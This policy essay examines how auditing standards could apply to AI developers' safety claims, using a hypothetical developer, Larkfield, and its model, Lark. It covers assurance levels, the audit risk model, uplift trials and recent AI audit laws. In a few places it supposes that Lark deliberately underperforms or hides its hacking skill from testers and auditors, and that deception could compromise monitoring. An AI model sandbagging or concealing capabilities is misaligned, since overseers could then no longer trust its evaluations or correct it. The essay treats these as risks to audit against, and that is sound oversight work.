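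Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

Other results were somewhat more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through most of the intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

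A developer might summarise this trial as showing that AI gives novices no meaningful help. If its safety framework treated a doubling of the success rate as material, an auditor should reject that summary, because the interval includes a doubling. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Under ISA 540, an auditor's range may be several times larger than a material error, but how the company discloses the uncertainty then matters more.

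Participants in the trial could elicit useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells from the models, but they struggled to get accurate answers on a more technical task, where the models often made mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A high score on a biology benchmark may therefore overstate what a beginner can get from a model. But 81% of the participants were undergraduates, and an experienced biologist might get much more. The models also dated from mid-2025, so the trial can't show how much newer ones would help.

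Researchers who run these studies know about most of these problems. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports what 16 of these researchers said had gone wrong or might go wrong. A developer may update the model during a study, so participants do not all receive the same help. People in the comparison group may use AI anyway. (Four people in Hong's internet group reported doing so occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.) Volunteers may differ from the people a safety decision is about, in this case would-be attackers.

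An auditor could check for the first two problems by inspecting the model versions and the participants' usage records. The third is harder to check because no developer can recruit a random sample of attackers. The auditor could confirm who took part and ask an expert how their skills compare with those of a plausible attacker.

The auditor should also ask about unpublished trials. The interviews covered 16 studies, and the researchers did not expect to publish three of them because of commercial or security concerns. These may be good reasons, but an auditor could still search Larkfield's contracts and payment records for unreported trials, as with missing test runs.

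### Future harm

When Larkfield says that Lark is safe to release, it implicitly forecasts how much harm Lark will cause. The auditor can test how Larkfield made the forecast, including whether it considered several kinds of attack and how much the forecast depends on each assumption. An independent range helps little if it is too wide. In the forecasting exercise described earlier, the typical AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about eight times the typical superforecaster's figure.

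Later events are also a poor check on a forecast. Serious harm might take years to appear, and investigators might never learn which model an attacker used. The forecast can itself change the outcome. If Larkfield predicts a serious attack and adds safeguards in response, the absence of an attack does not show that the prediction was wrong.

ISA 540 covers cases where uncertainty is so high that nobody can make a reasonable estimate. Accounting rules may then prevent a company from including a figure in its accounts, and may require it to disclose the uncertainty instead. For example, a company facing an unprecedented lawsuit might describe the claim without estimating its cost.

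Larkfield's auditor could apply the same reasoning and refuse to cover any figure for long-term harm. Larkfield would still have to decide whether to release Lark, and even a rough forecast could help. Larkfield could publish the forecast and the reasons for it, clearly marked as unaudited.

Forecasts over shorter periods are easier to check. Larkfield could predict how many confirmed cases of misuse it will find in the six months after release, using a definition and a level of monitoring that it sets in advance. If it predicts no more than five and finds 40, the next auditor will have evidence that Larkfield underestimates misuse. If it finds three, the auditor must still check that Larkfield did as much monitoring as it promised.

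## How should an opinion state its limits?

Larkfield's auditor has good evidence about how the test went, weaker evidence about how well Lark can hack, and almost none about future harm. A single conclusion covering all three would mislead readers about at least one. The IAASB lets an auditor give separate conclusions, with different levels of assurance, on different parts of a statement.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

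For reasonable assurance, the auditor must assess the risks of material error and understand the internal controls the developer uses to catch its own mistakes. The auditor can't rely only on asking staff whether the relevant controls exist, and must test how well they work before relying on them. For limited assurance, the auditor identifies where a material error is likely and considers how the developer prepared its figures. The auditor may examine fewer items, depend more on interviews and comparisons between figures, and do little or no testing of controls.

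At Larkfield, reasonable assurance might involve regrading 30 logs, rerunning 50 tasks and searching the billing records for missing runs. Limited assurance might involve recounting the score, interviewing the testing team, reading five logs, and checking whether 31% is plausible given the scores of Larkfield's earlier models. These limited checks would probably expose a wildly wrong score but could easily miss a dropped run. But if one of the five logs showed a successful attack marked as a failure, the auditor would have to keep working until it was clear whether the error was material.

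A limited assurance report usually needs a longer description of the work than a reasonable assurance report, because readers learn very little from "nothing came to our attention" unless they know what the auditor examined. The report must also warn that its assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given.

Two limited assurance opinions can involve very different amounts of work. The IAASB requires only that the assurance be "meaningful", which can mean anything from clearly more than trivial to just short of reasonable assurance. It adds that if an error would have serious enough consequences for users, reasonable assurance may be the only level that is meaningful to them. A claim that a model is below a danger threshold seems to be such a case.

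### The audit risk model

Auditors of company accounts sometimes plan their work with a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that a statement is materially wrong and the auditor approves it anyway. Inherent risk is the chance of a material error before anyone checks for one. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too.

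Suppose Larkfield's auditor aims for an audit risk of 5%, and puts inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. The chance that the published statement contains a material error is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. To meet the 5% target, detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.4, or 12.5%.

The auditor can use this limit to choose a sample size. In the earlier case where only six wrong marks separated Lark from the threshold, a sample of 30 logs would have a 12.8% chance of missing all six, which is just over the limit. A sample of 31 would lower that chance to 11.8%, so the auditor would need 31 logs. If Larkfield had no checks of its own, control risk would be 100%, the limit on detection risk would fall to 6.25%, and the auditor would need 39 logs.

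When audit risk is 5%, the share of clean opinions that are wrong can be higher. In 100 engagements like this one, 40 statements would contain a material error, and the auditor would catch 35 of those 40. If the auditor also approved all 60 sound statements, 5 of the 65 clean opinions, or 7.7%, would be wrong.

The International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200* treats such a formula as an optional planning aid. It says that assessing these risks is a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement. Financial auditors can at least base that judgement on long experience of similar companies.

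Nobody has a comparable record for AI evaluations. Estimating inherent risk would require counting the material errors in many developers' past claims, and estimating control risk would require finding out how often developers' internal reviewers catch such errors. Without this evidence, one auditor could put inherent risk at 40% and control risk at 30%, which would allow a detection risk of about 42%. Another could put both at 100%, which would allow only 5%. An auditor could therefore justify almost any amount of work by choosing convenient inputs.

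The three risks may also be linked, because errors that get past a developer's checks may be unusually hard to find. If Lark can hide its skill from Larkfield's testers, it can probably hide it from the auditor's testers too. An auditor who misses 12.5% of ordinary errors might miss nearly all of these.

The faults that reviewers missed in FrontierMath suggest that a larger sample may not help either. The PCAOB, the US regulator for auditors of listed companies, warns in *AS 2315* that an auditor can check every item and still miss a material error.

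The formula is most useful for the record and result claims. When a claim has no suitable criteria, as with "safe to release", the auditor can't estimate the chance of a misstatement because nobody has defined what would count as one.

### The four possible outcomes

An audit can have one of four outcomes. An unmodified conclusion, often called a clean opinion, means the auditor has enough evidence and found no material error. In a qualified conclusion, the auditor approves the statement "except for" a specified problem. In an adverse conclusion, the auditor rejects the statement. In a disclaimer, the auditor says there is not enough evidence to reach a conclusion.

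The choice between a qualified conclusion, an adverse conclusion and a disclaimer depends on whether the auditor found an error or lacks evidence, and on whether the problem is "pervasive". The IAASB calls a problem pervasive if it is not confined to specific parts of the statement, affects a substantial proportion of it, or is fundamental to readers' understanding. A material error leads to a qualified conclusion, or to an adverse one if it is pervasive. Missing evidence that could matter leads to a qualified conclusion, or to a disclaimer if its possible effects are pervasive. The auditor may also withdraw where the law allows.

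Missing evidence alone never justifies an adverse conclusion, because failing to confirm a statement does not show that it is wrong.

Some gaps in the evidence don't change the auditor's conclusion. Suppose a disk failure destroyed the logs of eight tasks marked unsolved. Even if Lark had solved all eight, its score would be 70 out of 200, or 35%. The PCAOB says auditors of accounts need not examine missing items if treating them all as errors would not change the result. Larkfield's auditor could likewise give a clean opinion on the threshold claim despite the missing logs.

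If the disk failure had destroyed the logs of 30 unsolved tasks, the score could be as high as 46%. That would matter to a customer comparing Lark with a rival, so a qualified conclusion that excluded those tasks would be reasonable. With 45 missing logs, the score could be as high as 53.5%. The auditor would no longer know whether Lark was above or below the threshold, and should disclaim a conclusion on that question unless a rerun or some other procedure could supply the missing evidence.

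If the auditor instead found that Larkfield's rules required ten attempts at each task, and that Lark scored 52% under those rules, an adverse conclusion on the published 31% would be appropriate.

Sometimes the developer causes the gap. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. This is a sensible way to weigh the company's other answers. But if Larkfield refused to hand over any logs, the auditor would still have to issue a disclaimer, unless other evidence showed that the score was wrong. Reporting the refusal in the disclaimer would probably do Larkfield enough damage.

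### Model wordings for Larkfield's four claims

The table divides Larkfield's four claims into parts. It assumes that the auditor did the work in earlier sections and found no material error.

| Claim | Form | Model wording |
|---|---|---|
| Record: the test | Positive | "In our opinion, Larkfield ran its 200 cyber tasks on the released version of Lark, in all material respects as its basis of preparation describes." |
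| Record: missing runs | Negative | "Based on the work described below, nothing came to our attention to suggest that Larkfield left out a completed run of these tasks." |
| Result | Positive | "In our opinion, the score of 62 out of 200 is fairly stated, in all material respects, under Larkfield's rule of one attempt at each task." |
| Capability: methods tried | Negative and conditional | "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that any of the six elicitation methods in Appendix A brings Lark to 50% with one attempt at each task, provided that Lark did not deliberately underperform. We did not test that condition." |
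| Capability: further tests | Findings only | "We gave Lark 50 new tasks and ten attempts at each. It solved 27. We draw no conclusion about what others could achieve with different tools." |
| Safety: own policy | Positive | "In our opinion, Larkfield correctly applied the 50% threshold in its safety framework to the reported score." |
| Safety: acceptable risk | Disclaimer | "We do not express a conclusion on whether Lark is safe to release, because we know of no suitable criteria for deciding this." |

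The claim about missing runs gets negative wording because it rests partly on Larkfield's written representation.

The auditor could not give a negative conclusion on the whole capability claim, such as "nothing came to our attention to suggest that Lark is a capable hacker", because limited assurance also requires suitable criteria. The auditor can give the negative conclusion on capability in the table only because its wording specifies the methods, the score and the number of attempts.

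The findings on the 50 new tasks are useful even without a conclusion because they show that Lark can pass 50% if it gets ten attempts. The IAASB allows an assurance report to include such findings if it keeps them clearly separate from the conclusions. If the auditor reported only findings, the work would be agreed-upon procedures, not assurance.

Ideally, Larkfield would drop the last claim before the work began, so the auditor would not need to disclaim it. Either way, the auditor must read the rest of any document that contains the audited statement. If Larkfield's announcement put the opinion under the headline "Independent audit finds Lark safe", the auditor would have to challenge the headline.

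The auditor may add an emphasis of matter, a paragraph that directs readers to something important in the company's statement. It can refer only to information the company has disclosed, such as Larkfield's ten-attempt score of 52% if Larkfield publishes it. If Larkfield leaves the score out, the auditor would instead have to decide whether the omission is a material misstatement and, if so, modify the conclusion.

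### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit supports. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders among them. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and their readiness dates for the levels above AAL-1 all depend on early investment.

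| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Prompts to several versions of a model; a few internal documents | Some internal workings of key systems; sample logs, computing records and staff interviews | Full internal workings of all models; training data; any process or decision | AAL-3 access plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections |
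| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Reliance on company statements | Heavy, and largely at face value | Uses company documents, but relies mainly on direct evidence | Verifies all material parts of the safety case directly | Assumes that the company may try to deceive |
| Example conclusion | Three weeks of tests found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Computing records show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Hardware checks and secure logs confirm that the company obeyed limits on dangerous fine-tuning |
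| Cannot detect | Skills that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware supplies | Entirely new evasion methods; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
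| Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Already achievable | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

Calling AAL-1 "limited assurance" could cause confusion, because limited assurance under ISAE 3000 still requires sufficient evidence for the conclusion, while an AAL-1 auditor takes most company statements at face value. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not count AAL-1 work as an audit.

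### Does a higher level make the conclusion more likely to be true?

Brundage and colleagues intend each level to describe how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, and they consider an AAL-3 conclusion highly likely to be true. But they define the levels mainly by what goes into the audit, such as months of work, documents and interviews. More of this work plausibly makes a conclusion more likely to be true, but that is untested so far, and they offer no measurements of how often audits at each level reach the wrong conclusion. Researchers could test it by planting errors in evaluation records and comparing how many errors AAL-1 and AAL-2 teams find.

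More effort mostly reduces detection risk, which is only one part of audit risk. Suppose two AAL-2 audits each have a detection risk of 10%. At a careless developer with an inherent risk of 80% and a control risk of 50%, audit risk would be 4%. At a careful developer with 20% for each, it would be 0.4%. Both reports would carry the same label, even though the first audit was ten times as likely to end in a mistaken approval. IFAC expects auditors to accept less detection risk where the risk of error is higher, so the careless developer should get the deeper audit.

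The level also matters less when an auditor finds a problem than when it reports finding nothing. If an AAL-1 team gets Lark to break into a realistic company network on the team's first afternoon, another year of access will add little evidence that Lark can do this.

A higher level usually also has a broader scope. AAL-1 is mainly about one system, while AAL-3 covers the whole company. If one developer has AAL-1 and another has AAL-3, a reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from stronger evidence and how much from broader scope. Reporting scope and confidence separately would be clearer.

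More access can't make up for missing criteria. An auditor with every log and full access to Lark could establish that it scores 31% with one attempt and 52% with ten, but would still not know which score to compare with the 50% threshold.

Access can, however, make a disagreement about criteria less important. Suppose Lark solved 3% of the tasks with one attempt, and 5% with ten attempts, better tools and extra training. It would be under the threshold whichever rule on attempts Larkfield chose, and would also be under a threshold of 20%. The auditor would still have to judge whether the tasks resembled real attacks.

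### When an opinion expires

The IAASB requires auditors to consider events up to the date of the report. After that, they have no duty to keep checking, but they must respond if they learn of a fact that might have changed the report had they known it then. If an engineer reveals in March that Larkfield hid a run before the auditor signed in January, the auditor may have to correct the opinion.

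A correct opinion can become out of date, and some of the four claims do so sooner than others. The record and result claims describe a past event, so they remain valid for the version Larkfield tested. The capability claim needs a new review after Larkfield trains Lark further or gives it a new tool or a larger computing budget, since even a tool or budget could improve its hacking without changing the model file. The claim can become out of date even if Larkfield changes nothing, because someone else may publish a better elicitation method.

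Claims about safeguards can expire within days. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to the surrounding system that make an audit out of date, such as new standing instructions, looser filters or a different rule for choosing which model answers a request. Suppose Lark's filter blocked 95% of hacking requests when audited, and Larkfield then relaxed it to block 80%. Four times as many hacking requests would get through, but the score on the 200 tasks would not change if Larkfield ran them with the filter off.

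Their proposed solution is "live certification". Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. A material change would automatically downgrade the certificate until the auditor had completed a review. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a review.

Larkfield and its auditor could agree in advance on what would trigger a new review. For instance, Larkfield could rerun the 200 tasks after every update and call the auditor back if the score was more than seven points above the audited 31%. With the invented figures used earlier, chance alone would trigger a review less than 2% of the time. Larkfield would have to compare each update with the audited version, not the previous update. Otherwise, five updates that each added five points would raise Lark's score to 56% without triggering a review.

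Any loosening of the safeguards should also trigger a review, whatever happens to the score. A fixed end date, perhaps six months after the report, would deal with changes outside Larkfield's control, such as better attack methods.

### The expectation gap

Readers may still misunderstand a carefully limited opinion if they expect more from auditors than auditors promise. Accounting researchers call this difference the expectation gap. Brenda Porter (1993) surveyed auditors, company officers, financial professionals and the public in New Zealand for *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap*. She attributed 16% of the gap to auditors who fell short of existing standards, 50% to standards that did not require things the public could reasonably expect, and 34% to unreasonable expectations.

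All three could arise with Lark. The auditor might fail to read the logs properly. The rules might not require Larkfield to publish its ten-attempt score, although an insurer could reasonably expect to see it. Or a customer might expect the auditor to guarantee that nobody will ever use Lark in an attack. Better explanations can help only with the last. Because AI evaluation has so few standards, the second is probably the largest part of the gap.

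Explanations may do little to correct even unreasonable expectations. In *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (2012), Gold, Gronewold and Pott gave German auditors, financial analysts and students a summary of a company's accounts. Some also received a full audit report explaining the responsibilities of auditors and managers, while others received only the opinion. The three groups disagreed widely about what auditors are responsible for, and the explanations did not narrow the gap.

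In focus groups for *Perceptions and Misperceptions Regarding the Unqualified Auditor's Report* (Gray, Turner and colleagues, 2011), people who used company accounts valued the audit but tended not to read the auditor's report in full. These studies are about financial audits, which are much more familiar than audits of AI evaluations, so readers of Larkfield's opinion may well understand even less of it.

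### Pass or fail, or a long report?

A simple pass or fail is appealing if many readers look only at the result. A hospital choosing software still has to decide whether to buy it after reading a page of qualifications. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by a US government agency that advises on technology policy, describes another argument, from an organisation that said audits should be as close as possible to yes-or-no questions if auditors could be liable for false assurance. An auditor can defend "the hashes match" in court much more easily than "the risk is moderate".

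The NTIA also observes that without agreed standards an audit may have to weigh several factors, and that it is then critical to disclose the audit's scope and method. A single grade would hide too much about Lark, whose test record is sound but whose score depends on the number of attempts, and for which no safety claim has been tested. A single grade can also hide strengths, as in the EU's platform audits, where one negative conclusion made the whole opinion on a platform negative, however well the platform did elsewhere.

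A long report can include all of this, but readers may miss the unfavorable parts, which may benefit the developer. The best compromise is probably a first page that gives a separate yes, no or "no conclusion" for each claim, with the level of assurance and the expiry conditions beside it. That page should also state, in the same size of type, that the auditor reached no conclusion on whether Lark is safe. The evidence would follow for insurers, regulators and others with time to study it. Nobody has tested whether readers of AI audits would understand this format better, so an auditor should try it with some real customers first.

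Larkfield will probably want something shorter for its website. The IAASB does not let auditors report through a symbol alone, so an "audited" badge would need a written report that readers could easily find, for example through a link. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a summary of a confidential report if the auditor attests that the summary is fair. Larkfield's summary would not be fair if it mentioned the 31% and the clean opinion but left out the ten-attempt result.

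## Who sets the criteria and who checks the auditors?

Larkfield chose its auditor, wrote the criteria and is paying the fee. New laws and pledges on AI audits change some of this, but they mostly leave the important thresholds to the developer. The table compares the main laws and pledges as of late 2026.

| Law or pledge | Is an outside review compulsory? | What the outsider examines | Criteria | Level of assurance |
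|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 for large developers | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework; internal controls | The law, plus thresholds that the developer sets | Not specified |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | State law | Not specified in SB 813 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Nothing | None | None |
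| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | In some cases, for companies that sign | The model itself, by testing it | The Code's rules on testing; the developer sets its own limits on risk | None |
| White House accord | No, the pledge is voluntary | Whether controls and monitoring work as intended | The developer's intentions | Not specified |

None of the five requires an outsider to conclude that a model is safe.

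### Illinois and the developer's own framework

Illinois has the most demanding law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and that it goes further than the laws in California and New York by requiring a yearly independent audit. The version the state senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) applies the audit requirement to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

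The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's section on safety frameworks, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. That section requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it, but lets the developer define its own capability thresholds. An auditor could therefore fault Larkfield for ignoring its 50% threshold. But if Larkfield raised the threshold to 70% and published a justification within 30 days, the auditor would have no obvious grounds to object.

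The safety claim could still enter the audit indirectly. The same section prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, much as California's SB 53 does. If Larkfield's claim that Lark is safe to release counted as a statement about catastrophic risk, the auditor would have to consider whether it was false or misleading. Because the rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, the auditor would judge whether Larkfield had reasonable grounds for the claim, which is much easier than judging whether Lark is safe.

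The Illinois senate's text requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it doesn't define "substantially" or choose between limited and reasonable assurance. The European Commission, by contrast, required reasonable assurance from the auditors of online platforms. Under the Illinois text, one auditor could spend three weeks on Larkfield and another six months, and both could report substantial compliance.

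### California, New York and the EU

California enacted two laws on audits on 9 September 2026. The first, whose final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a developer needs to comply with state law. Developers do not have to have one. By January 2028, a state agency must decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), a status for those with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The second law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bans anyone not on it from selling or conducting covered audits.

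An earlier draft of SB 813, from June, addressed safety much more directly. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), it would have had a state commission write "advanced safety standards". IVOs would have verified that a system's level of risk was appropriate, given its foreseeable misuses and the severity of the possible harm. Under an even earlier version, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court hearing an injury lawsuit would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care.

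Lawmakers dropped both ideas. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the outcome. Auditors will find the narrower task much easier, because they can test a control before anyone decides what level of risk is appropriate. IVOs will qualify by showing that they can assess AI risks, but a covered audit may not require them to do so.

New York's RAISE Act does not require a yearly independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But the three state laws share one core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so developers may use similar frameworks in all three states. If they do, New York regulators could learn something from the published Illinois audits.

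Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to have outside evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). The company itself then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The evaluator measures the model but does not give an opinion on that decision.

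### The White House accord

According to the National Law Review, the one-page accord of 29 September has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection mechanisms operate as intended.

The weakness is in the word "intended". Suppose Larkfield designed a monitor to catch half of all attempts to use Lark for hacking, and it does. The auditor could truthfully report that the monitor works as intended, even though half the attempts get through. To judge the monitor, a reader would also need to know what Larkfield intended and whether that was good enough.

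The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. It also does not set qualifications for auditors, specify test methods or require the results to be published, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators could learn more than a yearly auditor because they would work inside the company. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes the September proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give outside teams "employee-like access" to verify that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments. The teams would mainly check compliance, as in Illinois, but their access would also help them check facts that auditors otherwise take on trust. An evaluator who sat with Larkfield's testing team might notice a test run that is missing from the published statement.

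As one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, Apollo Research goes beyond compliance and examines what the models themselves do. But its work covers only one danger and doesn't establish whether the overall risk is acceptable. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its November investigation, but that investigation concerned the pace of research, so its report isn't a check on all of Anthropic's safety commitments.

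The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Embedded evaluators could help with the records, since they could watch tests as they happen. They may find it harder to stay independent, because after months of working beside a testing team they may come to like its members, share its assumptions or hope for a job there.

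Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. She wants measurement standards, ways to report failed checks to outsiders, and a duty to fix problems.

### Who should write the criteria?

The case for leaving the criteria to developers is that they know the most about their models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, defends this approach in SB 53. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government checks their claims. The report argues that AI changes so fast that early rules could entrench ineffective policies, and that disclosure will give lawmakers better evidence for later ones. This is a reasonable way to start, but the platform audits showed how long auditors can go on repeating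 management's definitions. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which gives some idea of how small the field is.)

Others want government to decide. In June, Amodei compared advanced AI models to aircraft and argued that the authorities should be able to block the release of models that fail high safety standards. Government has the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, but it may lack the expertise to write the tests and could be slow to update them.

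*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for a federal law that would build on the state laws. The company calls this "reverse federalism", and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI sees the state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard. Illinois lets developers define their own thresholds, so copying its rules into federal law would not by itself give government control of those thresholds.

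An industry standards body is a compromise between criteria set by AI companies and criteria set by government. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed such a body to test advanced models before release. It could draw on the companies' expertise and change its tests quickly. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a government agency oversees it. A voluntary AI body without such oversight might settle on whatever rules its least cautious member would accept.

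These proposals are easier to combine than they seem in the debate, because the criteria differ in kind. A standards body could settle the largely technical ones, such as whether to allow one attempt or ten and how to detect cheating. The 50% threshold is different because it affects how much danger Lark poses to others. Larkfield has the weakest claim to set the threshold, since it earns money from releasing the model while others bear much of the risk.

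### Freedman, Scholl and the credit rating agencies

A fourth answer is to let licensed private verifiers develop the tests and compete for work. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813. He argues that verifiers working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from political decisions. The policy researcher Keller Scholl disagrees. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, describes the plan roughly as follows:

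1. The government sets standards for outcomes, such as an acceptable level of risk.
2. It licenses private verifiers, which can lose their licences if they fail to uphold the standards.
3. Developers may choose to join. Those who do must get certified by a verifier, and they gain some protection from lawsuits.

Scholl expects competition to discourage verifiers from inventing better tests, although it is meant to encourage them. Scholl bases this on what credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies had government approval, as AI verifiers would. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate how safe each bundle was. If one agency would not give a bundle the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant one. By Scholl's account, penalties for bad ratings took about a decade to arrive and never threatened an agency's survival, while an agency that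 stayed out of the market would have lost business at once.

Scholl concludes that verifiers would do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and cost. He adds that customers may not demand better, because much of the harm from an AI model could fall on people who never bought it. The buyer of a building, by contrast, wants strict fire rules because a fire could destroy the buyer's own property.

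This could happen even if every verifier is honest. Suppose a state licenses four verifiers, which allow one, two, four and ten attempts at each task. Using the invented scores for Lark, they would report 31%, 42%, 49% and 52% respectively. Only the ten-attempt score is over the threshold, so Larkfield would hire one of the other three verifiers.

Freedman could reply that the government's standard should fix the number of attempts. That would stop this kind of shopping, but it would also move the choice of test from the verifiers back to the government. California has set no such rule, and under SB 813 each applicant for IVO status proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The final law still reduces the reward for shopping, because it doesn't require audits and gives certified developers no presumption in court.

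The comparison with credit ratings is strongest where mistakes take years to appear. It is weaker for the record and result claims, since a second auditor could regrade the same logs within weeks and expose a careless verifier's errors. For the safety claim, a verifier might approve a dangerous model and never be found out because no one happened to misuse it, whereas credit rating agencies faced defaults that everyone could count.

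Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one, but Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. There is good evidence that assignment can work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

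The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment contributed. The remeasuring also relied on a legal limit and an accepted way to measure smoke. Similar checks could be run on AI auditors' regrading of Lark's logs, but not yet on their judgment of whether Lark is safe. Verifiers could still compete, because whoever assigns the work could give more of it to those who find more planted errors.

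### Who pays and who may publish?

The Illinois and California laws let the developer pay the auditor but prohibit fees that depend on the result. The Illinois law also bars an auditor if either party has a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the client. Koivula and Tlaie point to other conflicts, such as evaluators who own shares in an AI company or later take a job there. An early version of California's AB 1405 would have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars them from seeking a job there during the audit.

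Koivula and Tlaie propose a shared fund that would choose and pay assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million for the leading companies, and even the lower figure should cover an audit at the highest AI Assurance Level. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies after a set period.

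The fund would remove the direct link between Larkfield and its auditor, but the industry would still have influence. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own body, provide the initial money. If contributions stayed voluntary, a company that disliked its assessor's findings could threaten to stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent this more reliably.

Control over publication matters almost as much as money. In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and must describe and justify the redactions. Under the senate's text, even the state may see only a redacted version. Because the developer makes the redactions, the auditor should at least be able to say publicly whether they make the report misleading. In California, IVOs must report each year on their methods and funding,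 but not on their findings.

In June, Anthropic proposed a stronger arrangement in its policy framework. An evaluator would publish a review of a developer's risk report and say whether it disagreed with the main claims, especially on the overall level of risk. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish what it liked, including concerns about the developer's conduct during the review. This would improve on Anthropic's own practice, since the company had kept a veto over the publication of METR's two 2026 reviews.

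### Competence and the supervision of auditors

The Illinois text requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. An accounting firm could therefore hire specialists instead of training its own. But the text does not create a licence, so the developer would initially decide whether its auditor qualifies. California's registry may not open until a year after the first Illinois audits are due.

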